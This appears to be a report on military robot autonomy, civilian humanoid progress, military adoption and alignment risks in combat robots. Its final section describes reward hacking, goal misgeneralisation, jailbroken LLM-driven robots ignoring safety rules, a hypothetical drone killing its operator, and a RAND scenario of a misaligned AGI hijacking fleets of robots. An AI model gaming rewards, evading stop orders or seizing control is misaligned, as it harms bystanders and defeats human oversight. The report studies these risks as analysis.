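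Cost matters at least as much as weight. If a good computer and sensors cost $3,000, they would make a $500 drone seven times as expensive, and the army would lose them on every flight. They would add only about 0.01% to the cost of a $25 million aircraft built to return. It makes sense to give the aircraft the best computer available and to let a soldier with a headset do most of the thinking for the drone, since the soldier survives and can fly another one.

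Jamming is a reason to make small drones more autonomous, because they lose their radio links more often than any other military robot. But terminal guidance can steer a drone for the last few seconds of flight, and at short range a cable can replace the radio link for the whole flight. Both are cheaper than a drone that can interpret its surroundings. Full autonomy becomes more attractive at distances a cable cannot cover, and when there are too few pilots for all the drones that have to fly at once.

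Deception is a stronger reason to keep people involved. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable and plywood decoys, smoke, fake bunkers and cloaks that hide body heat. China reportedly trains soldiers to exploit weaknesses in enemy AI. CSIS argues that recognition software can pick up details that tired pilots miss. The software may well be better than pilots at spotting decoys it has seen before, but a person is more likely to notice something odd about a new one. Large machines can compare readings from several kinds of sensor, which helps because a plywood tank has the right shape but gives off no engine heat.

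Steckler expects the divide to last, with many cheap drones under human control and far fewer large autonomous ones. He thinks the computing and sensors for an aircraft like the YFQ-44A are nearly within reach, but that small drones still need significant breakthroughs. Better chips could narrow the gap. A processor that costs a few thousand dollars today may cost a few hundred in several years, which would make it easier to justify putting one in a $500 drone.

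The table shows how far each function had come by late 2026.

| Function | State | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fly a preset route to fixed coordinates | Routine | Choose the target and plan the route |
| Mark vehicles and people in drone video | Routine | Check the result and decide whether to attack |
| Steer a small drone into a chosen target | Routine in some units | Fly to the area and select the target |
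| Help a drone navigate without GPS | Routine, but less reliable in poor visibility | Correct the course or take over |
| Cross open sea without a crew | Trials | Set the route and handle difficult waters |
| Fly as an escort to crewed fighters | Trials | Assign tasks and authorise weapons |
| Drive across country without an operator | Trials, mainly American | Drive nearly all robots in actual combat |
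| Divide targets among a swarm | Trials | Supervise, with at least one pilot |
| Carry out a whole small-drone attack from a general goal | Not yet reliable; Russia's V2U is closest | Most of the mission, with a crew of three to six |
| Reliably tell a fighter from a civilian, or a working tank from a wreck | Absent | Make the judgement |
| Capture a position without human direction | Absent | Drive the robots and fire their weapons |

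## What can civilian robots do now, and how quickly do armed forces adopt them?

Outside driving, the civilian robots that do the most work are rarely the most versatile. Amazon had more than a million robots in its warehouses by mid-2025, but most only carry shelves or parcels across a flat floor. Robots that can handle unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar rooms are mostly in trials and small deployments. Armed forces have begun testing some of these, but the US military often takes many years to get a civilian technology to ordinary units.

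### Warehouses, factories and inspection rounds

The best evidence that civilian robots can handle varied objects comes from warehouses. Amazon's engineers reported in 2025 that a robot had put more than 500,000 items into crowded fabric shelves at about the speed of a person. The items differed so much in shape and stiffness that fixed movements would not have worked. But the robot always did the same job in the same kind of place, and it could leave the most awkward items to people.

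Humanoids, robots with roughly human proportions, have done simpler work. Figure AI says that by late 2025 its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina. They ran for about 1,250 hours, which works out to roughly one part every 50 seconds. By then, Agility Robotics' Digit had moved more than 100,000 plastic boxes at a warehouse in Georgia.

These totals show that the robots can keep working, but not how often a person had to step in. Suppose a robot loads 600 parts in a shift, and each failure stops the line for two minutes. The factory loses 12 minutes per shift if the robot succeeds 99 percent of the time, and an hour if it succeeds 95 percent of the time.

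Four-legged robots are further along because most of their jobs involve only walking and looking. Boston Dynamics' Spot can follow a recorded route around a factory, climb stairs, read gauges and return to its charger without anyone steering it.

### Ten thousand Chinese humanoids

Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoid robots. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reports in *Pentagon bierze na celownik humanoidy. Stawka jest ogromna* (2026) that China's Unitree and AgiBot each delivered more than 5,000 in 2025, while Tesla, Figure and Agility together delivered about 450. Chinese humanoids often cost less than $20,000, compared with $50,000 to $100,000 for Western ones. Totals for 2026 are not out yet.

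Many buyers are universities and laboratories that want a robot to experiment on, so fewer robots are at work than the 10,000 sold. According to Rzeczpospolita, Chinese companies are expanding sales quickly even though their software is unfinished, partly because robots in use produce data for improving the next generation.

Walia (2026), in *China is exploring humanoid robots for war*, reports that a Chinese humanoid called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in under nine seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 seconds. Thompson (2026), in *Humanoid 'Olympics' reveal why the US can't compete with China's robots*, attributes China's lead more to its network of suppliers than to the competing robots themselves. Sprinting requires strong motors and good balance, which would also be useful in a military robot, but it does not require a robot to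 pick anything up or work out where to go.

### Do robots still fail nine in ten household tasks?

AI-powered robots fail nine in ten everyday tasks, according to a finding from Stanford University's AI Index cited by Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace. The figure closely matches the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a 2025 contest in which the best entry completed about 12 percent of its attempts at 50 household chores. That contest ran in simulated homes, so if it is the source, the figure does not come from tests of physical robots.

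The chores also took many steps. A robot might have to cross a room, open a cupboard and put several things in the right places. If it gets each step right with probability p and cannot recover from mistakes, it completes an n-step chore with probability pⁿ. A robot that gets each step right 80 percent of the time would complete a ten-step chore only 11 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it would succeed 90 percent of the time.

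Newer results with physical robots are much better, but the developers chose the tasks:

| Robot or model | Task | Result | Was the setting new to the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist's GEN-1 (2026) | Several simple jobs, such as folding a box | 99 percent success | No, it had about an hour of robot data for each job |
| Dyna's DYNA-2 (2026) | 14 handling tasks | 53 percent on average | The tasks were new to the robot, since it had trained only on video of people |
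| Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 (2025) | Folding laundry | More than two hours without interruption | Yes, a home and clothes it had not seen |
| Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 (2025) | Making espresso drinks | 13 hours of operation | No, it had practised on the task |

The nine-in-ten figure is therefore out of date for single chores that developers have prepared a robot to do. It may still be about right for a long list of chores in a house the robot has not seen before, but none of these tests covered that case.

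In 2025, the Toyota Research Institute tested its robots more carefully than most developers do. It ran about 1,800 trials on real robots without telling the testers which model was in control. Robots that had first trained on many other tasks needed a fifth to a third as much data to learn new ones. This is good evidence that broad training helps, but it does not show that a robot can work unsupervised.

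Factories need more than a high success rate from robots. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) used 149 criteria, including safety, speed of response, cost and ease of integration, to assess 324 models that can control robot arms. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria, and most were strong in one area and weak elsewhere. A language model made most of the 48,276 judgements, and the researchers checked its work against experts' opinions. The scoring was deliberately conservative, so some models may have lost points only because their developers had not published the relevant tests.

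### The Army's humanoid contest

The Pentagon was paying for humanoid research before most of today's humanoid companies existed. DVIDS (2015), a Pentagon media service, reported that 23 teams competed in the DARPA Robotics Challenge finals in June 2015, where robots had an hour to complete eight tasks with a deliberately poor link to their operators. A South Korean team won, and the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) came second.

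Eleven years later, the US Army was still finding out what humanoids could do. Its xTechHumanoid competition opened in August 2025 and was meant to speed up development of prototypes that could work alongside soldiers (Hepburn's *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers* (2025)). The Army received 103 proposals and chose ten finalists, nine of which demonstrated their technology at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, on September 9 and 10, 2026 (蕃新聞's *美國陸軍機器人競賽評選贏家 推進人形科技軍事探索* (2026)). The event schedule, NCMS's *Joint Summit Robotics in Sustainment 9*, allotted each finalist about 70 minutes for a demonstration, a pitch and questions.

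The Army named five winners on September 11, according to Targeted News Service, though many reports appeared only in October. Only one winner, IHMC, makes a complete humanoid, although the rules allowed for two. InternetUA's *Військові США обрали найкращих бойових роботів-гуманоїдів* (2026) describes the other winning products as two power systems, a set of touch sensors for robot fingertips, and software that turns a commander's intentions into robot actions.

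IHMC's robot, Alex, has 29 joints and ballistic protection, and combines AI with human control, according to TechSpot's *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026). These features don't indicate how often Alex succeeds at a job. The finalists showed hardware on a demonstration range, and using it in battle remains an aspiration.

Judging by the budget, the Army seems to regard this as a survey of the market. The winner with a complete robot could receive up to $75,000, and follow-on contracts are capped at $1.25 million in total, enough to buy 12 to 25 humanoids at Western prices. The Army will next work on batteries and other power supplies, which 蕃新聞 describes as a possible obstacle to using humanoids and other robots in the field.

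### Foundation's missing contract

Foundation, a San Francisco startup, has made much bolder claims than the Army. Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China* reported that Foundation had won a $24 million contract for its Phantom humanoids, which the company hopes will break into enemy positions in place of soldiers. The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son* described the $24 million as several research contracts. Eric Trump, the president's son, advises the company, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called the deal "corruption in plain sight".

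Federal spending records show no such contract with Foundation, according to Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields*. They show four contracts, worth $3.22 million in total, with Boardwalk Robotics, which Foundation owns. IHMC, Boardwalk's research partner, won its own award a year earlier, so the larger figure may include money that went to IHMC.

Foundation also said it had sent two robots to Ukraine in February 2026 to try out supply runs and reconnaissance. Several outlets repeated this, and The Business Standard's *Could humanoid robots become the next soldiers on the battlefield?* added that weapons tests were taking place there. But Craig Smith, a journalist who travelled with the team, said the robots never crossed the border. Ukraine's Brave1 cluster confirmed that no demonstration took place, and one of Foundation's founders later wrote that he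 "didn't mean to suggest we'd actually delivered a demo". These statements come from an unsigned report by Focal News, a small local site, but the people who made them were in a position to know.

Foundation has demonstrated its robot, the Phantom MK-1, loading mortar shells, but during a visit in July the robot failed to do so in 15 minutes. It also has no battery and cannot get up after a fall. The company says that the MK-2, which it has not shown in public, will fix both problems and run for about six hours on a charge. Foundation aims to make up to 40,000 robots a year by the end of 2027. *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026) reported in September that the company had put about ten into use, by its chief executive's count.

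Even if the Phantom worked, it would have to outperform simpler machines. Scott Patterson, a former marine who now runs a laundry robotics company, watched the mortar video and said "you don't need a humanoid robot for that", because an automatic turret could do the job. Humanoids make more sense inside buildings, where stairs, doors and tools are designed for the human body. Foundation's chief executive wants to send them in to reach a particular target instead of bombing the whole building, but he has only described the idea so far.

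### Scout AI and Ukraine's plans

Scout AI makes Fury, a vision-language-action model for military ground vehicles and drones. Semafor's *Pentagon taps humanoid robot startups* groups Scout AI with Foundation among the young companies that hope to build robot armies with the Pentagon.

In early 2026, Scout AI demonstrated Fury at a military base in California. An operator gave a written order to destroy a blue truck. A large language model divided the job among smaller models on an off-road vehicle and two drones. The vehicle drove off and released the drones. They found the truck, and one blew it up.

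That went well beyond anything Foundation has shown, because software handled the whole sequence after the order. But the company knew in advance what the target looked like and roughly where it was. One success is also weak evidence of reliability, since a system that fails 95 percent of the time still has a 5 percent chance of succeeding on a single attempt. Regular use by soldiers is still a plan.

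Ukraine has the most ambitious timetable. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots*, reported on September 30 that the former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, hopes to send robots resembling humanoids to the front by the end of March 2027 and to mount an attack with no foot soldiers by September 2027. Amir (2026), in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, expects simpler wheeled machines to win out over humanoids because they cost less and already work. A humanoid would be worth the extra money only if it could reach places that Ukraine's remotely driven ground robots can't.

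### Why armies are slow to adopt what they could buy

No army can adopt a good combat humanoid today because nobody makes one. But armies have been slow to adopt even technologies that anyone could buy. Hobbyists had quadcopters in 2010, and Ukrainian units were using them by 2014, but the US Army didn't start its main course for attack-drone operators until 2025.

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 weapons directive, argues in his adoption-capacity theory that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Few countries can afford aircraft carriers, so few have them. When an innovation is cheap but requires new careers, tactics and chains of command, young organisations and those used to experimenting adopt it quickly, while rich, old ones may not.

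Small drones fit the theory well. They cost little, but an army that relies on them needs thousands of pilots, people to assign radio frequencies, and officers willing to spend less on tanks or helicopters. In 2024 Ukraine created a separate military branch for uncrewed systems. Yet Steckler reports that even Ukraine's senior leaders at first resisted cheap attack drones, and later fibre-optic ones, because they seemed too low-tech. Units at the front kept asking for them, and the alternative was to lose more ground.

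Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, focuses on how widely a technology spreads after its invention. He warns against the "innovation fallacy", the assumption that whoever invents a technology will gain the most power from it. He argues that the United States overtook Britain and Germany partly because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers who could put new machines to use across the economy. On this view, an army with a few excellent robotics laboratories would gain less than one with thousands of sergeants and mechanics who can repair robots and know when not to trust them.

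These theories are easier to apply after the event than before it. If an army adopts a product late, one can always find an organisational reason, even if it was simply a bad product. The best test is whether two organisations with access to the same machine use it differently.

### Apaches and Shadows

The US Army ran something close to that test with its Shadow drone. Infantry brigades had used the Shadow for years to watch the ground around them and considered it a "valued asset", according to Jim Lollar, a former operator. Helicopter units got the same aircraft and considered it "just a liability". Organisation clearly mattered, though the two kinds of unit also wanted the drone to do different things.

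Pairing helicopters with drones had started well. In Iraq in 2006, Task Force ODIN combined drones with Apache attack helicopters. Its aviation commander, A.T. Ball, told Steckler that this raised mission success from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. That would mean up to three-quarters fewer failures, but the figures are his estimate, not the result of a controlled trial. The task force kept changing its equipment and chose the aircraft to suit each mission.

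From 2014 the Army made the pairing of helicopters and drones part of its permanent structure, and experimented less. It was retiring its old scout helicopters and chose the Shadow drone to fill the gap, because soldiers already knew it and an Apache pilot could take control of it from the cockpit. Officers tried to teach Shadow operators to think like helicopter gunners instead of asking what new tactics drones made possible.

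Apache crews were already busy, and working with the drone drew their attention away from their own sensors. The Shadow was also slow to launch and performed poorly in bad weather. One company commander said his unit did not use its Shadows on deployment because it had "more reliable and lethal" ways to find the enemy. In 2016, the general in charge of the Army's aviation centre rejected calls for more drones, arguing that they would take money from crewed aircraft.

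The units that left their Shadows behind were probably right, and soldiers who disliked change shouldn't be blamed for the failure. The fault lay higher up in the Army, which kept the pairing until 2025 and spent hundreds of millions of dollars and millions of hours of work on it. Steckler finds it paradoxical that the military resists new methods but won't give one up after choosing it.

The same could happen with robots that carry supplies. An army could buy 10,000 of them and claim to lead the world while its units leave them in storage. Hours of use would be a better measure of adoption than the number bought.

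Civilian adoption can also be slow. Amazon took 13 years after buying its first robot maker to reach a million robots. Rzeczpospolita reports that Hyundai's workers have gone on strike over plans to bring large numbers of Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoids into its car factories. Soldiers generally can't strike, so a determined army could move faster than Hyundai if the robots were good enough.

### How China connects its robot makers to its army

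China's robot industry gives its army far more to copy than the American industry gives the Pentagon. Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with 32,200 in the United States, according to Vision of Humanity's summary of an article by Andreas Urbanski for the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank. Most of these robots weld, lift or paint, and none could be used in combat. But Urbanski argues that factories that make batteries, sensors and motors for civilian robots can also make them for military ones.

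The Chinese government promotes this through military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in 2015. The policy encourages private companies to sell to the armed forces, and universities and military laboratories to share research and equipment. It aims to overcome an old separation between China's state-owned arms makers and its more inventive private companies. A country with a slow, closed defence industry needs such a policy, so having one doesn't prove that Chinese companies and the armed forces work together well.

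Some evidence suggests that China's army is interested in commercial robots. Chinese soldiers have trained with Unitree's robot dogs, whose design owes much to American military research. TechSpot reports that Reuters reviewed more than 100 procurement notices, patents, military studies and other documents in September 2026, and found that China was speeding up research on humanoids for war and planning to deploy them eventually. Urbanski writes that China also trains robots for combat in dedicated centres, which would be a military counterpart to its civilian training grounds.

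Urbanski thinks a shrinking population gives China another reason to build robots that can fight. China's workforce may fall by at least a quarter by 2050. But only about two million of its 1.4 billion people serve in the armed forces, so a shortage of recruits is unlikely to be urgent. A wish to fight with fewer casualties seems a better explanation.

Ding argues that China is better at inventing new technology than at getting ordinary firms to use it. Robots may be an exception, given how many China's factories have installed. China's army has a different problem, because it has not fought a war since 1979. It can watch what works in Ukraine, but it cannot find out which of its own robots its soldiers would choose not to take into combat.

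Nobody outside China seems to know how many robots its combat units have, how much autonomy they use or how often they fail. Procurement notices show attempts to buy robots, and state television shows robots working during filming, but neither shows whether a battalion uses them every week. It is also unclear how willingly companies such as Unitree help, since the army could buy their robots through a dealer without asking them.

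### American drones with Chinese parts

The United States also depends on China's drone industry. Chinese companies make 90 percent of the drones in the American commercial market and more than 80 percent worldwide, according to Steckler. Many small drones on the Pentagon's approved list still contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers. One manufacturer said that American rules against Chinese components made building a drone "literally 100 times more expensive". That is surely an extreme case, but a smaller increase in cost would still matter for a weapon that an army expects to lose.

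Motors are a particular problem because China makes 90 to 98 percent of the permanent magnets in drone motors and robot joints, and has tightened its controls on rare earth exports since 2025. If each joint needs one motor, a humanoid like Alex needs 29. At that rate, Foundation's target of 40,000 robots a year would take more than a million motors. The United States leads in the advanced chips that run AI on board a robot. But drones need larger numbers of simple chips for flight control and communications, and China is on course to dominate that market.

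In July 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would stop the Pentagon from buying, leasing or using humanoids from companies with links to China, Russia, Iran and other countries that it considers adversaries (section 163). Supporters fear that a robot in a base or depot could map the building and send the data abroad. They have some reason to worry, as security researchers reported in 2025 that a Unitree humanoid was sending data to Chinese servers every five minutes.

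The ban is not yet in force. Defense Daily reported that Senate Democrats blocked the Senate from taking up its version of the defence bill because of concerns about the Iran war. No final version appears to have become law by early December.

A ban on Chinese humanoids would have little effect on the Pentagon today, because it has no regular work for humanoids. The ban would matter more if the robots became useful. A thousand Chinese humanoids at $20,000 each would cost $20 million, while a thousand Western ones would cost $50 million to $100 million at current prices. An army with cheap robots can afford to break more of them in tests. Even with a ban on finished robots, American companies would still depend on Chinese magnets unless they found another supplier.

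### How long would a civilian lead last?

How quickly armed forces adopt a civilian technology depends on what they have to change to use it. The US Air Force gave its staff a chatbot about two years after ChatGPT appeared, because they could use it at their existing desks. Robot dogs reached bases even faster. Boston Dynamics put Spot on general sale in 2020, and by 2021 Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida was using robot dogs from Ghost Robotics for patrols. Driverless vehicles have taken longer. Waymo opened its driverless rides to the public in 2020, but the Army's vans were still in trials on its bases in 2026.

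Armed forces take longest to adopt technology for combat units in peacetime. The 15-year gap between the hobbyists' quadcopter and the US Army's attack-drone course may be the most relevant precedent for a robot that soldiers would have to depend on. Even a change that needs no new technology can be slow. For example, the US Army took from 2013 to 2025 to develop and settle on a new fitness test.

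War shortens the delay in adoption but does not remove it. Ukrainian units took about four years to adopt the quadcopter, though Ukraine was not at war until 2014. The United States agreed in May 2023 to let Ukraine have F-16 fighters, a 1970s design, but the first did not arrive until August 2024, and pilots needed several more months to use them well.

The table gives rough estimates of the time from routine civilian use to routine military use. Each rests on only a few cases.

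| What the military adopts | In peacetime | In a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Software for computers it already has | 1 to 2 years | Months |
| Commercial robots for bases and depots | 1 to 7 years | Up to 2 years |
| Robots that combat units rely on | 7 to 15 years | 1 to 4 years |

No civilian sector routinely uses humanoids that can do general work yet, so the delay between civilian and military adoption has not begun. If warehouses start using them routinely in 2028, American depots might get them between 2029 and 2035, and combat units no earlier than 2035 unless there is a war. A country already at war could have them in combat units between 2029 and 2032. China might adopt them sooner than the American peacetime estimate because its army can buy from the largest manufacturers at home, but there is too little evidence about its units to say how much sooner.

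Civilians could keep their lead even after an army adopted a particular robot. If an army takes seven years to field a robot released in 2028, soldiers will get it in 2035, when companies will already be selling something better. The gap would be much smaller if the hardware stayed good enough and most of the progress came from software, because the army could install new software on the robots it already had. It would still have to test each update and persuade commanders to accept it.

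## Would a military lead make robots harder to align?

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its designers and legitimate overseers intend. A robot can work reliably and still be misaligned. For example, a drone whose developers rewarded it only for hitting tanks might hit one just as a school bus passes. Missing a tank because of fog would instead be a failure of reliability.

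If militaries got capable robots first, the first ones in wide use would probably be better at obeying commanders than at sparing bystanders. There is little evidence for this, because hardly anyone has published alignment experiments on weapons.

### What alignment asks of a military robot

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, define alignment for combat systems as consistency with the goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement that commanders set. Browne works for the US Air Force and Bailey for the National Intelligence University. Their example is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target. It has to respect no-strike zones and cease-fires, and it must not find "creative" reasons to attack something outside its authorisation. In practice this comes to four demands:

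- Follow lawful orders, including orders that replace earlier ones.
- Stay within the commander's limits on area, time and targets.
- Stop when an authorised person says so.
- Refuse orders that are clearly unlawful.

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons roughly covers the first three. For example, trained operators must have clear procedures for switching off a weapon's functions. But the directive does not require a weapon to refuse anything. It places the duty to follow the law of war on the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon.

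### When a robot loses contact

These demands conflict most sharply when the radio link fails. Suppose a commander sends a drone to hunt for missile launchers, jamming cuts the link, and the commander then orders a cease-fire. The drone will break the cease-fire if it carries on, but if it always gives up when the link fails, the enemy can stop any attack by jamming.

A sensible rule depends on how likely it is that the orders have changed. Let q be the chance that the commander has cancelled the mission, V the benefit of completing a mission that still stands, and C the harm of completing a cancelled one. Carrying on is worthwhile if

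(1 − q) × V > q × C, or q < V / (V + C).

If C is 50 times V, the drone should carry on only while q is below about 2 percent. If commanders cancel 1 percent of such missions per hour, q reaches that limit after about two hours. A robot carrying water could continue much longer, because an unwanted delivery does little harm. Orders to attack should therefore expire sooner than orders to deliver supplies.

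The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems explicitly required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle, if it lost its communications link, not attack targets an operator hadn't already selected. The 2023 version omits this rule, although its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still implies much the same.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that armies should rely less on constant control of robots. Commanders would instead set a robot's purpose and limits in advance, as they do for junior officers, and let the robot work out how to act. The researchers accept that the analogy is imperfect, since officers and their subordinates are supposed to trust each other and a machine cannot return that trust. A robot may also misinterpret what the commander meant in complicated surroundings.

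A stop order may arrive too late even when the link works. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an autonomous weapon may act faster than a commander can intervene. If the video reaches the operator two seconds late and the operator needs three seconds to react, a drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 140 metres before it gets the order.

Stopping can be dangerous too. A ground robot that halts in the open may get the wounded soldier it is carrying killed, and the enemy may capture and use a drone that lands undamaged. An army also has to make sure that only its own people can send the stop order.

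### REBAR and the bystanders

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, May 2026), short for Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness, presents a way to measure part of this. The work was funded by DARPA. It starts with the Pentagon's five principles for AI, which are that it be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. It breaks these down into 43 attributes, then 121 behaviours, and finally 135 things that a simulator can record, such as whether a drone detected a particular vehicle.

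A tester describes a mission in ordinary language. A language model turns the description into settings for a simulator, and other software varies conditions such as the weather and the number of bystanders. Each recorded item gets a pass or a fail and a difficulty score from 0 to 100. The easiest condition sets the difficulty score, so a flight in thick fog but no rain counts as easy. This stops a drone from getting too much credit for a success, but it can also make a failure in fog look like a failure on an easy test.

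For a group of items, the score is the lowest difficulty among those the drone passed, and the "confidence" is the share it passed. Suppose a drone passes all three items in a group, with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. It scores 30 with 100 percent confidence. If it fails the easiest item, its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to 67 percent, so the score means little without the confidence.

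Diller and colleagues tried this on a simulated four-rotor drone that had to find and report military targets, such as a mobile radar, in 215 different set-ups. The drone was good at telling bystanders from enemies and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets that had bystanders near them, even in set-ups rated as easy. The researchers conclude that nobody should use it where civilians are likely to be present.

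The drone had already recognised the bystanders, so better vision would not have solved this problem. The cause may simply be that none of the software's checks before engaging a target concerned bystanders. It checked only for a confident detection, views from several angles and consistent labels. The result is good evidence that a drone can succeed at its mission while endangering civilians, but it doesn't show that training for war makes a robot misaligned.

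The researchers tested only one drone system. They note that simulation can't establish whether a physical kill switch works or whether the hardware resists tampering, so REBAR leaves much of the third demand, stopping when told, untested.

### How a military lead could make alignment worse

A household robot can have a simple rule against hurting anyone, but a combat robot has to learn to hurt some people and spare others, so a mistake about who someone is can kill. This claim rests only on argument, though it is fairly safe. In an analogous case from language models, Jan Betley and colleagues in 2025 trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and it began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. A model might therefore learn to use force lawfully without becoming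 generally malicious, if its training makes the legitimate purpose clear.

Experiments with games show that software can earn rewards in ways its designers did not intend. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat race that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished. Applying this to weapons is only an analogy. Suppose one version of a drone's software destroys its target on 90 percent of flights and harms a bystander on 5 percent, while a more cautious version manages 80 percent and 1 percent. If developers reward only hits, training will favour the first version. To make it favour the cautious one, they must deduct the reward for more than 2.5 hits each time a bystander is harmed. If cameras record only one in five of those cases, the deduction for each recorded case must exceed 12.5 hits. A developer who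 trained software on the strike records behind Ukraine's points system would face the same problem.

The most famous military example is a thought experiment. In 2023 Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel, described a simulated drone that killed its operator because the operator kept preventing it from earning points. He later explained that the simulation had never been run.

Browne and Bailey warn that a vision system trained mostly in desert may struggle in jungle. A weapon can pass a field trial as a prototype, which is level 7 of 9 on the Pentagon's scale of technological readiness, and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. Sometimes a program stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained one on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. If every launcher on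 a test range stood at the end of a dirt track, a drone might learn to attack whatever it found at the end of a track. The experimental evidence comes from games and image recognition, but armies are more likely than most companies to use robots in places where they could not train them.

Opponents could manipulate a robot's inputs, and experiments have tested this on actual robots. Perlo and colleagues review research in which people got commercially available robots to ignore their safety rules and carry out harmful tasks, a weakness the robots inherited from the language models that controlled them. With vision-language-action models, a misleading scene or piece of text can also lead to dangerous movements that defences designed for words or images alone do not catch. A combat robot may be harder to mislead with words, because it can accept only encrypted orders, but the enemy can still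 control some of what it sees.

Ukraine's use of terminal guidance shows that militaries are under real pressure to build weapons that can act without a communications link. An article in War on the Rocks makes a similar case for the Indo-Pacific, where American forces expect to fight without reliable communications. The claim that this pressure will make weapons less aligned rests only on argument. A drone that steers itself for ten seconds into a target that a person chose is still largely under human control. The risk grows the longer a weapon operates without a link, because nobody can correct it and its developers may never learn what it did.

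Nearly all of this applies to military robots whether or not they come first. A military lead would affect civilian robots mainly if companies built them on models already trained for war. That seems unlikely for robots that handle objects, because most of their training data is civilian. An army would more likely take a civilian model and train it further.

### Millions of robots, one update

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), warns of a danger that does not depend on what a robot's developers trained it to do. Millions of robots are in use, and their number is growing quickly. Someone may also develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual task a person can. If many robots shared a software weakness, a hostile state or a misaligned AGI could use it to take over all of them and direct them intelligently. The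 most dangerous robots would be those that can move around freely, handle objects skilfully and run a powerful AI on board. In one of the paper's scenarios, hijacked vehicles, drones and other robots attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while others block the roads emergency services need.

Vermeer and colleagues present an argument without an experiment or an estimate of probability, and they acknowledge that experts disagree about when AGI might arrive. But the concern about shared software is sound. Suppose each of a million robots has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of doing something dangerous in a given year. That gives about 100 incidents a year, which the police and the manufacturers can deal with one at a time. If the same chance applies to a single update that all the robots receive, the average is still 100 a year, but nothing happens in most years, and in about one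 year in 10,000 all million robots go wrong together.

The main proposals are to design robots for safety from the beginning and to prefer specialised ones:

- Give a robot only the sensors, strength and computing power that its task requires. A hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid.
- Control it with narrow AI instead of AGI.
- Install updates only while it is plugged into an authorised charging station.
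- Give authorised people an encrypted channel through which they can take over.
- If it malfunctions, have it avoid people first and critical infrastructure second, then go somewhere safe to wait for repair.
- Ban the sale to civilians of armed, generally capable robots that run on AGI.

Vermeer and colleagues admit that most restrictions would have an economic cost, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. They leave aside robots that an enemy country builds for war, so their paper isn't directly about a military lead. By their standards, today's small attack drones are fairly good designs except that they carry explosives, since they do one job and have too little computing power to run an advanced AI. A military lead in humanoids would be more worrying, because an armed humanoid with a powerful computer would combine most of the features that Vermeer and colleagues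 want to keep apart.

### Why armies might do better than companies

Armed forces have strong reasons to want robots that obey. A weapon that ignores orders may kill its own side, and a commander can't plan a battle around it. *Warfare* (2026) quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who in 2005 praised robots because "they don't forget their orders". The White House has since demanded AI that is steerable and controllable. Hepworth and colleagues write that the use of a weapon always follows a chain of human decisions, so there is always somebody to hold responsible.

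Military missions can also be easier to specify. "Search this valley for launchers until six o'clock" includes a place, a target and a time limit, all of which "help around the house" lacks. Companies can sell household robots without any agency's approval, and the buyers may have small children and never read the instructions. Millions of these robots could cause more accidents in total than military robots, even if each one is much safer.

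But an army's own interest protects its soldiers better than it protects strangers. A drone that turns back towards its own trench is a disaster for the army that launched it, while one that hits the wrong car on the enemy's side does that army little direct harm, and the army may never learn of the mistake. Customers and their neighbours, by contrast, can sue a company whose robot hurts them. Armies therefore have a stronger incentive to make robots obey than to make them careful around strangers, and the drone in the REBAR test had the same imbalance.

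### Is obedience the same as alignment?

A robot that carries out every order isn't aligned, because it would obey a thief, a mutineer or an officer who wants to kill civilians. Human soldiers have a duty to refuse such orders. According to Deccan Herald's *Trump has put the military in an impossible situation*, an American military court ruled in a case about the My Lai massacre of 1968 that obeying an unlawful order is no excuse if a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would know it was unlawful. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard ask whether an embodied AI should refuse such orders too.

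Replacing soldiers with obedient robots removes people who might object. Suppose each person involved in a massacre has a 10 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. Among 30 soldiers, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. Among three drone operators, it is 27 percent. Real soldiers influence one another, so their choices aren't independent, and one refusal may not be enough to stop the killing. Several men at My Lai refused to shoot, but the massacre continued until a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed and confronted the troops.

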